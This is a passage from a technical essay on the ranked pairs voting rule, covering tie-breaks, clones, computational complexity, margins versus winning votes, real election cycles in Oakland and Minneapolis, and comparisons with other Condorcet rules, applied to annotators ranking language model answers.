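So far the margins have been distinct, or tied only where the order did not matter, but ranked pairs needs at least seven people to resolve a three-way cycle without a tie-break. Each person agrees with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so five people supply at most ten votes for the three winning sides. Each side needs at least three, so the votes are either 3, 3, 3 or 4, 3, 3, and there is always a tie for the smallest majority. Four people can't form a three-way cycle of strict majorities, and six can form one only with three equal margins. With seven, if three people rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B, the majorities have 5, 5 and 4 votes, and A wins. A developer who collects three rankings for each prompt will therefore need a tie-break for every three-way cycle.

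Tideman's original solution was to consider every possible order of the tied majorities. Each order yields a ranking, and every option that comes first in at least one ranking is a winner. In the cycle of Ines, Omar and Ruth, all three margins are 1. The procedure discards whichever majority comes last in the order, so the possible rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and all three answers tie. One more ballot is always enough to break such a tie. A fourth person with the ranking A, B, C would raise two of the margins to 2 and reduce the third to 0, so A would win alone. If the group needs a decision and has no further ballot, Tideman suggested drawing one voter at random and choosing that voter's favourite among the tied options. Giving each option an equal chance instead would reward a side for nominating clones.

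He could prove independence of clones only when there were no awkward ties, but he conjectured that it held in general. Ties can separate clones in the ranking. If three voters rank the candidates w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; and z, y, w, x, then y and z are clones and every margin is 1. Taking the majorities for z over w, w over x and x over y first gives the ranking z, w, x, y, with the clones at opposite ends.

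The conjecture turned out to be false. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, a, b, b′, c, d, e and f, of whom b and b′ are clones. All margins are 1 or 3. Candidate a loses to f by 3 and to c by 1, so it can win only if chains of other majorities overrule both defeats:

- The chain that overrules f runs from a to d to e to b to f, with a margin of 3 at each step. It requires b to be below d and e.
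- The chain that overrules c runs from a to b to c, with a margin of 1 at each step. It requires b to be above c. But c beats d by 3, and nothing can overrule that majority, so b would also have to be above d.

One candidate can't be ranked both above and below d, but two clones can be ranked on either side of it, with b above c and b′ below e. Under a suitable tie-break, the ranking is a, b, c, d, e, b′, f, and a wins. If b′ withdraws, a can no longer win under any tie-break, so the clone's presence has changed the result for a candidate outside its set.

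Zavist and Tideman fixed the rule by using one voter's ranking to order the tied pairs. To order two tied pairs, take the member of each that the voter prefers; the pair whose preferred member ranks higher comes first. If both pairs have the same preferred member, the voter's ranking of the other members decides. If a pair has a margin of zero, the voter's preference takes the place of a majority. This treats all clones the same way, so ranked pairs is independent of clones in every case.

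In the three-person cycle, the voter chosen to break the tie gets their last choice. Suppose Ines, who ranks the options A, B, C, breaks the tie. The pair A and B comes first, then A and C, then B and C. The procedure keeps A over B, keeps C over A, and discards B over C, so C wins. The same happens to Omar or Ruth if one of them breaks the tie instead. The voter's ranking only determines which pairs come first, and the majorities in those pairs may go against the voter.

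### The cost of treating options equally

A computer program could avoid all this by putting tied pairs in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. Many studies define ranked pairs this way. The rule is then fast and always gives one ranking, but it favours some options because of their names. For example, if two voters disagree about two options, alphabetical order determines which one ranks higher.

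Considering every order treats all options alike, but the number of orders grows quickly. In the seven-candidate example, ten majorities tie at 3 and eleven at 1, which allows 10! × 11!, or about 145 trillion, orders. No shortcut is likely to work in general, though a program might be able to skip many orders because most lead to rankings that others also produce. *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (Brill and Fischer, 2012) proves that deciding whether a given option wins under at least one tie-break is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and a fast method for one such problem would provide a fast method for all.

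Their proof turns logical puzzles into elections. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that must all hold. For each variable, the election contains four options in a cycle with margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. Ranked pairs keeps both majorities of 4 but can keep only one of the two majorities of 2. The tie-break decides which, and the two possibilities stand for "true" and "false". Each condition also has its own option, which beats a further option, d, by 2. Ranked pairs discards that defeat only if a chain of kept majorities leads from d to the condition's option through a variable whose value satisfies the condition. So d wins under some tie-break exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and anyone who could quickly find all the ranked pairs winners could quickly solve all such puzzles.

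The result is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. Finding one winner is easy, since any tie-break will do, and so is checking a proposed ranking. Zavist and Tideman showed that a ranking is a possible result exactly when, for every X above Y, a chain of majorities leads down the ranking from X to Y, with each link at least as large as any majority for Y over X. Brill and Fischer also expect few ties when the voters greatly outnumber the options, as they do in most elections. For River, a similar method that keeps at most one majority against each option, Malanowski (2025) proves in *Conquering the Multiverse* that one can find the winners under all tie-breaks in polynomial time.

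The main ways of breaking ties compare as follows:

| Tie-break | Treats options equally | Treats voters equally | Independent of clones | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed order of pairs | No | Yes | Not for every order | Yes |
| All possible orders | Yes | Yes | No | No known method |
| One voter's ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each voter's ranking in turn, with all resulting winners tied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

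Berker and colleagues analyse the last of these. It looks best in the table, but it often leaves several winners. In the case of Ines, Omar and Ruth, all three answers win. Drawing the tie-breaking voter at random yields a single winner and gives every voter the same chance of being drawn, but the result then depends on luck.

### Margins and winning votes

Ranked pairs needs a measure of how strong a majority is, such as the margin. The Schulze method needs one too, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) also allows the ratio of the votes on the two sides or the number of votes on the winning side, called winning votes. If all voters rank every option without ties, the choice of measure makes no difference, because a larger margin then always means a higher ratio and more winning votes.

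Winning votes and margins can order majorities differently when some voters leave options unranked or tied. *Stable Voting* (2021) compares a majority of 51 to 49 with one of 50 to 0 in which another 50 voters are indifferent. The first majority has more winning votes (51 against 50), but the second has the larger margin (50 against 2), even though half the electorate expressed no preference.

Supporters of winning votes argue that margins reward dishonest voting. *Here is my argument that "margins" methods have a critical strategy*, a mailing-list post, describes an election in which 46 voters list only A and leave B and C tied below it. Another 44 like B best, then A, then C. Five have the ranking C, A, B and five C, B, A. On honest ballots, A beats both of the others. Suppose that the 44 pretend to prefer C to A. This creates a cycle:

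| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 54–46 | 8 |
| A over B | 51–49 | 2 |
| B over C | 44–10 | 34 |

With margins, ranked pairs discards A over B, so B wins and the lie succeeds. With winning votes, it discards B over C, so C wins. That is the worst result for the 44, who would have done better to vote honestly. The protection from winning votes depends on A's supporters leaving B and C tied. If they rank B second, B beats C by 90 to 10 and A over B is the weakest majority by either measure, so the lie works under both.

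The case for margins depends on what voters mean when they leave two options tied. Suppose two voters are indifferent between X and Y, and then one decides for X and the other for Y. It seems natural that their changes should cancel out. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) calls the general form of this condition Tiebreaking Compensation. Rules that use only margins satisfy it, because the difference between the two sides stays the same. Winning votes violate it, because each side gains a vote and the majority becomes stronger. Someone who thinks tied options mean indifference has reason to prefer margins, while someone who thinks voters leave options out as a defence may prefer winning votes.

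The choice between margin, winning votes and ratio makes no difference for the 100 annotators, because they all rank all three answers. It can matter if annotators can declare a tie, or if different numbers of people compare each pair. For example, a result of 6 to 0 has a smaller margin and fewer winning votes than one of 60 to 40, but a far larger ratio. The choice can also matter in real elections, where many voters rank only some of the candidates.

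## Majority cycles in real elections

Cycles occur among real voters, but seldom in political elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and only two had no Condorcet winner. A 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, and a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis each had a three-way cycle among the leading candidates. Both cities use the alternative vote, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. The ballots from both races are public, so anyone can run ranked pairs on them and compare the results.

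### Oakland, 2022

The candidates in Oakland's District 4 were Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, counted 26,432 ballots that ranked at least one of them. Todd and Volić's margins differ from his by up to 43 votes, perhaps because the two counts treat irregular ballots differently:

| Pairwise majority | Votes (McCune) | Margin (McCune) | Margin (Todd and Volić) | Ranked pairs |
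|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick over Manigo | 12,352–11,753 | 599 | 557 | Keep |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 12,421–12,165 | 256 | 299 | Keep |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 11,370–11,322 | 48 | 46 | Discard |

With either set of margins, the ranking is Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo. Hutchinson also became the official winner, but only after four months and a judge's ruling.

The count should have eliminated Manigo first, since he had 8,190 first choices to Hutchinson's 8,227 and Resnick's 10,015. Hutchinson would then have beaten Resnick by 256 votes. But 235 ballots had a blank or a write-in candidate in first place, and the county's software ignored them in the first round instead of moving the next choice up. This put Hutchinson last, with 8,112 votes to Manigo's 8,153, so he was eliminated. Resnick then beat Manigo and took office in December. The county announced the error later that month,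 and Resnick resigned. In March 2023 a judge declared Hutchinson the winner, according to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*.

Such a small error could change the winner because the three candidates formed a cycle. Hutchinson wins the final round if Manigo is eliminated first, Resnick wins if Hutchinson is, and Manigo wins if Resnick is. The result therefore depended on the 37 first choices separating Hutchinson and Manigo. Ranked pairs has no rounds, so it would not have used those first-round totals.

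The ballots also provide a real case of the fault Tideman found in the alternative vote: a candidate can benefit from losing support. McCune points out that if 40 people who ranked Resnick first, Manigo second and Hutchinson third had put Manigo first instead, Manigo would have overtaken Hutchinson, Hutchinson would have dropped out, and Resnick would have won. Under ranked pairs, this change only reduces Resnick's margin over Manigo from 599 to 519, and Hutchinson still wins.

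### Minneapolis, 2021

Five candidates ran in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin each lost to all three of the others by about 2,000 votes or more. Those three, Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon and Robin Worlobah, formed a cycle. Todd and Volić give margins of 225 for Arab over Gordon, 73 for Gordon over Worlobah, and 15 for Worlobah over Arab. Ranked pairs discards Worlobah's win over Arab, which leaves the ranking Arab, Gordon, Worlobah. However, Todd and Volić name Worlobah as the ranked pairs winner in their list of winners under different voting rules.

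An earlier study of the same election makes it possible to check. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the number of voters with each ranking of the three leading candidates. Adding up those ballots produces almost the same margins:

| Pairwise majority | Votes | Margin | Ranked pairs by margins | Ranked pairs by winning votes |
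|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab over Gordon | 4,324–4,099 | 225 | Keep | Keep |
| Gordon over Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 73 | Keep | Discard |
| Worlobah over Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 19 | Discard | Keep |

(In their text, McCune and McCune give Gordon 4,098 votes against Arab, one fewer than their own table of ballots implies.)

Arab therefore wins under ranked pairs as Tideman defined it. Worlobah, the official winner, wins if majorities are measured by the number of winning votes instead of the size of the lead. The two measures disagree because 1,572 of Arab's supporters ranked neither Gordon nor Worlobah. Only 7,343 voters expressed a preference between those two, compared with 8,093 between Worlobah and Arab. Gordon's majority over Worlobah has a larger lead than Worlobah's majority over Arab, but fewer votes.

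Winning votes may well explain the discrepancy, although Todd and Volić present their analysis in terms of margins. The same explanation fits a second election in their list, a 2022 council election in Aberdeenshire, Scotland, in which three candidates beat everyone else and formed a cycle. Moray Grant's only defeat was by about 9 votes, Hazel Smith's by about 14, and Sam Payne's by about 70. Ranked pairs using margins would discard Grant's defeat and elect Grant, but Todd and Volić name Payne as the winner. Payne could win under winning votes if relatively few voters had an opinion on the matchup Payne lost.

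Todd and Volić compared ranked pairs with two related rules, minimax and the Schulze method, on all 16 political elections in their data that had no Condorcet winner. The three rules picked the same winner in 14 of them. In the other two, minimax produced a tie and the list gives no winner for the other rules. This agreement is not very surprising, because with only three candidates and no tied margins, all three rules disregard the weakest majority in the cycle and so pick the same winner. With more candidates the rules can disagree, but not if the additional candidates all lose heavily, as Anderson and Gaskin did. Still, a city choosing between the three rules has little reason to expect different winners.

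### Voters who leave candidates unranked

The counts above treat all candidates left off a ballot as tied for last place. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, call this the weak order model. It takes the ballot literally, but it leaves many voters out of comparisons between candidates they didn't rank. In Oakland, 3,740 voters ranked only Resnick, so they were not counted in the comparison between Manigo and Hutchinson, which was decided by 48 votes. In Minneapolis, voters could rank at most three of the five candidates, so some may have had preferences they couldn't express. McCune suggests that the cycle there might have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five.

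One can get an idea of how much this matters by filling in the missing preferences. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, do so by assuming that people who rank only one candidate would divide the remaining places in the same proportions as other supporters of that candidate. For example, 3,095 of Resnick's supporters put Hutchinson second and 3,180 put Manigo second, so the 3,740 who ranked only Resnick would split 1,845 to 1,895. Applying this procedure to the two elections changes the margins considerably:

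| Pairwise majority | Unranked candidates tied | Rankings filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Resnick over Manigo | 599 | 116 |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 256 | 850 |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 48 | 98 |
| Arab over Gordon | 225 | 181 |
| Gordon over Worlobah | 73 | 217 |
| Worlobah over Arab | 19 | 175 |

Both cycles survive, and ranked pairs still elects Hutchinson and Arab. Since everyone now has a complete ranking, winning votes give the same result as margins. But Arab's victory now depends on very few votes. If four voters who rank Arab just above Gordon swapped the two, Arab's margin over Gordon would fall to 173, ranked pairs would discard that majority instead, and Gordon would win. The assumption behind the procedure could easily be wrong by more than four votes, because people who rank a single candidate may be indifferent between the others or may differ from that candidate's other supporters.

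Borda scores are even more sensitive to the treatment of unranked candidates. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. If unranked candidates get nothing, the Minneapolis ballots give Arab 8,361 points, Gordon 7,807 and Worlobah 7,691. Another version that McCune and Wilson consider gives each unranked candidate one point, which reverses the order, with Worlobah at 10,085, Gordon at 9,871 and Arab at 9,675.

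### How often there is no Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić assembled four collections of rankings, three from elections and one from an online polling service:

| Collection | Contests | Mean number of options | Mean number of voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 328 (100%) |
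| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

(For the internet polls, the two means cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

The American collection contains 510 local, state and federal elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The Scottish one covers almost all council elections from 2012, 2017 and 2022, most of which filled several seats. The Australian elections are for mayors in New South Wales and for the state legislatures of New South Wales and Victoria. The polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a vote.

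In political elections, more than half the voters often share a first choice, which rules out a cycle at the top. Elections without such a majority rarely produce one either. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 of these elections in America, and report that an earlier study of 147 of them found just one without a Condorcet winner. That is 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for Todd and Volić's American collection.

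None of these percentages exactly measures how often cycles occur. The share of contests without a Condorcet winner can overstate the frequency because it includes contests that have a tie but no cycle. If A and B tie and both beat C, for instance, no option beats every other. The share can also understate the frequency because it leaves out contests where a Condorcet winner exists but some of the options it beats form a cycle.

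Ties matter most in small groups. If 30 people each chose between two options by tossing a coin, they would tie 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for 5,000 people. Todd and Volić's figures don't show how many of the 5,884 internet polls without a Condorcet winner had cycles and how many had only ties.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) does distinguish ties from cycles. Most of its "elections" are sets of rankings from sports, music charts and statistical tables rather than ordinary votes. In a Formula 1 season, for example, the drivers are the candidates, and each race counts as one vote, ranking them by finishing time. To compare twelve such datasets on equal terms, Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 elections from each, with 15 candidates and 30 votes. Of these elections, 86 per cent had a Condorcet winner. Another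 8 per cent had only a weak one, a candidate who loses to nobody but ties with somebody. In the remaining 6 per cent, every candidate lost to another, which requires a cycle.

The share of elections with a Condorcet winner varied widely between datasets. It was about 96 per cent in the datasets whose rankings closely resemble one another, such as a month of daily Spotify charts from one country. The lowest share, 37 per cent, came from rankings of cities by quality of life. Another 28 per cent of these elections had a weak Condorcet winner, and in the remaining 35 per cent or so, every city lost to at least one other. The voters in these elections are twelve statistical indicators, each ranking the cities by a different aspect of life, and a city that does well on one may do badly on another.

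The 37 per cent figure needs some caution because all 500 city elections come from a single table of 216 cities and twelve indicators. For each election, Boehmer and Schaar picked 15 cities at random and drew 30 votes from the twelve indicators, so every election includes some indicators more than once. The figure describes that table well, but it is not an average over many independent cases in which criteria conflict.

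### Evidence from surveys

Most countries don't ask voters to rank candidates, so researchers often turn to surveys. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001), Kurrild-Klitgaard found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they preferred as prime minister. At the time, he knew of no other example from a large electorate. In *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (2016), he identified a possible second case among Republican voters in the United States, where polls in 2015 suggested a cycle between three candidates for the presidential nomination, Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker.

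These cases show that cycles can occur in large electorates, but a search for examples can't show how common they are. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the observed cases and concluded that their practical importance was "still unsettled". In a later study, the largest based on surveys, Barbaro and Kurella found a cyclic majority in only one of 253 national elections, and the result held up when they allowed for sampling error. Together with the ballot data, this is strong evidence that cycles are rare when a large electorate chooses between a few parties or candidates.

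### A few annotators and many answers

Unlike voters in a national election, annotators who compare a language model's answers are few, may have to judge many answers, and have no parties or campaigns to tell them which differences matter. Each of these conditions makes it more likely that there is no Condorcet winner.

Small groups often get close majorities wrong. Suppose 52 per cent of a large population prefer answer A to answer B. A random group of 5,125 people, the average size of the Scottish electorates, will have a majority for A 99.8 per cent of the time. This falls to 59 per cent for a group of 33 and 53 per cent for a group of three. A small group can therefore have a cycle when the population has none, or miss a cycle that exists in the population.

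The number of options matters because a Condorcet winner has to win 4 contests when there are 5 options and 14 when there are 15. The number of three-option sets that could form a cycle grows faster, from 10 to 455.

The internet polls are the nearest match in size, with a few dozen voters and about nine options. The city rankings are a better match for the kind of disagreement in the example of the 100 annotators, who each judged answers by accuracy, brevity or friendliness alone. Real annotators probably fall somewhere in between, because most will care about several qualities at once, so their rankings should agree more than the twelve indicators do. A developer who expects to find a Condorcet winner 99 per cent of the time, as in political elections, is probably too optimistic. The polls suggest a rate closer to three quarters, although they were not designed to represent annotators and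 some lacked a winner because of ties.

When a small group of annotators does produce a cycle, the developer can ask more people from the same population to check whether it arose by chance from who was in the group. If it did, it should tend to disappear as the group grows, but it will remain if the population itself is divided, as in the case of the 100 annotators.

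## Where ranked pairs disagrees with other rules

Ranked pairs, minimax and the Schulze method agreed in nearly all the real elections above, but they can pick different winners when four options form overlapping cycles. These margins are enough to separate them:

| Pairwise majority | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 12 | Keep |
| C over D | 10 | Keep |
| B over D | 8 | Keep |
| D over A | 6 | Discard, because A is above C and C is above D |
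| A over B | 4 | Keep |
| B over C | 2 | Keep |

All the margins are even, so McGarvey's method can produce a group with these margins from 21 pairs of people. Ranked pairs gives the order A, B, C, D, which overrules only the majority that prefers D to A.

All three cycles in this example include D over A. In the cycle of A, B and D, the weakest majority is A over B, with a margin of 4. Ranked pairs still keeps A over B, because it has already discarded D over A. Several other rules treat A over B differently.

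### The other rules on the same margins

Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is B. B loses only to A, by 4, while the worst defeats of A, D and C are by 6, 10 and 12.

The Schulze method compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than any chain from Y to X. The chain from B to D to A has a strength of 6. The only chain from A to B is the direct majority, with a strength of 4, so B ranks above A. B also has the stronger chains against C and D, and the full ranking is B, A, C, D. The two methods differ in how they treat the majority for D over A. Schulze uses it as a link in the chain from B to A, while ranked pairs discards it because two larger majorities, A over C and C over D, contradict it.

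Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a more cautious rule. It discards the weakest majority in every cycle at the same time, then elects whichever options are left undefeated. Here it discards D over A, A over B and B over C, which leaves A and B undefeated. At least one option always survives, but if several do, the group still needs a tie-break or a runoff.

River works like ranked pairs but keeps at most one majority against each option. Here it keeps A over C, C over D and A over B, so A wins. These majorities leave B unranked against C and D, so they are enough to choose one answer but not to score all four.

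Kemeny's rule (also called Kemeny–Young) adds up the margins of the majorities that each possible ranking contradicts, and picks the ranking with the smallest total. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only the majority for D over A, which has a margin of 6. Any ranking with D above A must contradict the majority for A over C or the one for C over D, so its total is at least 10. Kemeny's rule therefore gives the same ranking as ranked pairs. So does Slater's rule, which minimises the number of majorities contradicted and ignores their size. The Borda rule also gives A, B, C, D, with scores of 68, 66, 61 and 57 in a group of 42.

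| Rule | Winner | The cost of overruling a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | A | More than that of overruling any number of smaller ones |
| Kemeny | A | Its margin |
| Slater | A | The same for every majority |
| River | A | As in ranked pairs, but nothing if a majority against the same option is already in place |
| Borda | A | No separate cost; all of an option's margins, for and against, go into one total |
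| Minimax | B | Its margin if it is the winner's worst defeat, otherwise nothing |
| Schulze | B | Nothing if a stronger chain runs the other way |
| Split Cycle | A and B | Nothing if it is the weakest in some cycle |

*The River Voting Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2026) gives a profile with six options in which ranked pairs, Schulze and River each choose a different winner.

### From counting majorities to ranking them by size

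Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs look like three unrelated ideas, but Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, show that they belong to a single family. Choose a positive number *p* and give each ranking the cost

$$\sum m^{p},$$

where the sum runs over the margins *m* of all the majorities that the ranking overrules. The ranking with the lowest cost wins. As *p* approaches 0, every term approaches 1 and the rule only counts majorities, which is Slater's. At *p* = 1 it adds up margins, which is Kemeny's. As *p* grows, large margins matter more and more, until each term exceeds the sum of all smaller ones. If no margins tie or equal zero, the result from then on is always the ranked pairs ranking.

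How large *p* has to be depends on the election. In the profile above, every value of *p* gives A, B, C, D, because 6<sup>*p*</sup> is always less than 10<sup>*p*</sup>. If the margin of A over C rises to 14 and that of D over A to 12, with the other margins unchanged, ranked pairs keeps both majorities. It then has to discard C over D and A over B, so its ranking becomes B, D, A, C. Kemeny still gives A, B, C, D, because that ranking overrules a single majority of 12, while B, D, A, C overrules majorities of 10 and 4, a total of 14. The two penalties, 12<sup>*p*</sup> and 10<sup>*p*</sup> + 4<sup>*p*</sup>, are equal when *p* is about 1.37. Above that value, the family gives the same ranking as ranked pairs.

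Aazami and Bray also prove that powers of the margin are the only continuous weights that meet a few modest conditions. Multiplying all margins by the same number must not change the result, a larger margin must never count for less, and only the size of a margin may matter. Anyone who accepts these conditions and wants to add up the weights of overruled majorities can choose only the power, *p*. Ranked pairs is at the high end of the range of *p*. For one majority with a margin of 30 to outweigh ten with margins of 28, as it does under ranked pairs, *p* has to be more than 33.

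Every rule in the family puts a Condorcet winner first, so the choice of *p* matters only when there is a cycle. Minimax and Schulze both choose B in the original profile, and no value of *p* gives that result, so neither rule belongs to the family.

### When a third option changes the order of two others

From the 100 annotators' preferences, ranked pairs ranks answer A first, B second and C third. If the developer withdraws B, C beats A by 60 to 40. The order of A and C reverses even though no annotator has changed their mind about either. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that ranked pairs has the same failing when someone tries to control an election by changing the list of candidates. The winner of the full election can lose when only two candidates stand.

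Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out such reversals. It requires the group's order of two options to depend only on how each member orders those two. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that if there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible profile into a transitive group ranking while meeting this condition, ranking X above Y whenever everyone does, and not simply following one person's preferences.

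Cycles explain much of the difficulty of satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a rule meets this condition and follows the majority whenever there are only two options, a cycle forces it to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which isn't a ranking. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that don't follow majorities.

Ranked pairs therefore shares this fault with every serious alternative that produces a ranking, but the degree varies. Under the Borda rule, withdrawing one option can reverse two others even without a cycle. If three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. If C is withdrawn, A beats B by 3 to 2. This can't happen under ranked pairs, because without a cycle its ranking agrees with every pairwise majority. Even with a cycle, removing the option ranked first or last leaves the order of the rest unchanged.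 Aazami and Bray prove this for their whole family of rules. In the annotator example, only withdrawing B, the middle-ranked answer, causes a reversal.

Holliday and Pacuit think that some reversals are right. They discuss a cycle like the annotators', in which a candidate loses narrowly to a rival who loses to a third candidate by a larger margin. They would elect the narrow loser, but if only these two candidates stood, they would elect the rival, whom the majority prefers. They consider the third candidate relevant because the group has majority preferences about that candidate too, and an electorate with a cycle is "in a sense incoherent". Their argument depends on the assumption that votes about B have some bearing on the choice between A and C.

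They propose a weaker condition, stability for winners. If X would win without Y, and a majority prefers X to Y, then X should still win when Y joins. Ranked pairs violates even this in the four-option profile. Without C, the weakest majority is A over B, so B wins. When C joins, A wins instead, even though B beats C by 2.

Electing B instead also violates the condition. Without B, the winner is A, who beats B by 4 and so should still win when B joins. The condition therefore requires both A and B to win, and any rule that elects only one of them violates it. Split Cycle satisfies it by electing both, which leaves the group without a decision.

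### Adding an option that everyone thinks is worse

It seems especially odd for an option to affect the result if everyone agrees that another one is better. Social choice theorists call such an option Pareto-dominated. Döring and colleagues show that ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all fail to ignore these options, while River does ignore them. In one of their examples, relettered here, 22 voters choose between W, X, Y and W′, an inferior version of W:

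| Majority | Margin | Ranked pairs with W′ | Ranked pairs without W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W over W′ | 22 | Keep | |
| W over X | 10 | Keep | Keep |
| W′ over X | 8 | Keep | |
| Y over W′ | 6 | Keep | |
| X over Y | 4 | Discard | Keep |
| Y over W | 2 | Keep | Discard |
| Winner | | Y | W |

W′ changes the winner because it completes a chain from Y to W′ to X, which overrules the only majority against Y. Supporters of Y could nominate W′ for this purpose. Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, because W and W′ have different margins against X and Y and so can't be clones.

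Under River, W wins with or without W′. River keeps W over W′ first. It then skips Y over W′ because it has already kept a majority against W′, and skips W′ over X because it has already kept W's larger majority over X. As a result, no chain can pass through W′.

This is a practical advantage if a language model produces the options. A worse copy of an answer is easy to make, and one copy is enough to cause the fault in the example. However, the fault appears only with certain margins. In the earlier case, the model produced D, a weaker version of B, and the 100 annotators' winner stayed the same.

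### When extra voters get a worse result

People should not get a worse result because they took part in a vote. This is the participation criterion, and ranked pairs fails it. To see how, raise B's margin over D in the four-option profile from 8 to 14. The ranking is still A, B, C, D. Then three more people vote, all with the ranking D, A, C, B:

| Pair | Margin before | Decision before | Margin after | Decision after |
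|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 12 | Keep | 15 | Keep |
| B over D | 14 | Keep | 11 | Keep |
| D over A | 6 | Discard | 9 | Keep |
| C over D | 10 | Keep | 7 | Discard |
| A over B | 4 | Keep | 7 | Discard |
| B and C | 2 for B | Keep | 1 for C | Discard |

The new ranking is B, D, A, C. By voting, the three elected B, their last choice, when A, their second choice, would have won if they had stayed home. Their support for D made D's margin over A larger than C's margin over D, so ranked pairs now keeps D's win over A. Since B beats D by a wide margin, this also places B above A.

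The name "no-show paradox" has more than one meaning, as *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) explains. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams introduced it in 1983 for cases like this one, in which new voters make their last choice win. Hervé Moulin later used it for any failure of participation. In a related failure, new voters make their first choice lose, which violates a condition called positive involvement. Holliday and Pacuit point out that Split Cycle avoids both of these extreme cases. In the example, Split Cycle picks both A and B before the three people vote and only B afterwards, so B was already a winner without their votes.

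Other rules share this problem. Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four options, every rule that always picks a single winner, and picks the Condorcet winner when one exists, sometimes violates participation. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that with four or more options, violations become unavoidable at 12 voters. For four options and at most 11 voters, a computer search found a rule, written as a long look-up table, that satisfies participation. With three options, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, minimax satisfies a version of participation that allows for ties.

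Minimax satisfies positive involvement with any number of options. A new voter who puts X first reduces all of X's defeats by one, and can't reduce any other option's worst defeat by more than one. But minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) shows that no rule can satisfy positive involvement, always elect Condorcet winners, never elect Condorcet losers, and also be resolvable, which means roughly that ties are rare or easy to break. Minimax lacks the protection against Condorcet losers, Split Cycle lacks resolvability, and ranked pairs lacks positive involvement.

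The Borda rule satisfies participation, because each ballot gives more points to the options its voter prefers, but it can reject a Condorcet winner. Under ranked pairs, which does not satisfy participation, collecting more judgements from people who dislike an answer can cause that answer to win. This is a danger for developers even though annotators seldom know enough about the likely result to influence it by abstaining.

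### Whether larger majorities deserve priority

The case for ranked pairs depends on preferring larger majorities to smaller ones. One possible reason is that they are better evidence. Condorcet thought of votes as judgements about a question that has a right answer, and of voters as more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that each person independently identifies the better of two options with probability *q*, where *q* is more than one half. If neither option was more likely to be better beforehand, a majority with margin *m* makes the odds in favour of its winner

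$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{m}.$$

If *q* is 0.6, a margin of 6 gives odds of 11 to 1, and a margin of 12 gives odds of 130 to 1, so larger majorities are much better evidence on this view. But evidence from several majorities also accumulates. We combine it by multiplying the odds, which means adding the margins, so the ranking most likely to be true is Kemeny's, which overrules the smallest total margin. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) recounts this result, which the economist Peyton Young derived from Condorcet's approach. It also notes that Kemeny originally defined his ranking as the one with the fewest disagreements with individual voters, summed over all pairs.

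The evidence view therefore supports giving larger majorities more weight, but not absolute priority. In the altered profile, ranked pairs overruled majorities of 10 and 4 to keep a majority of 12. With *q* at 0.6, the two overruled majorities together give odds of 292 to 1, compared with 130 to 1 for the one it kept.

The view also fits the 100 annotators' votes badly. The most likely ranking is A, B, C, and 180 of the 300 pairwise votes agree with it, so the best estimate of *q* is 0.6. But if each annotator had that probability of being right about A and C, the chance of 60 or more being wrong would be about one in 24,000. The annotators are judging three different qualities, and each group may be right about its own, so a much better explanation is that there is no single right order.

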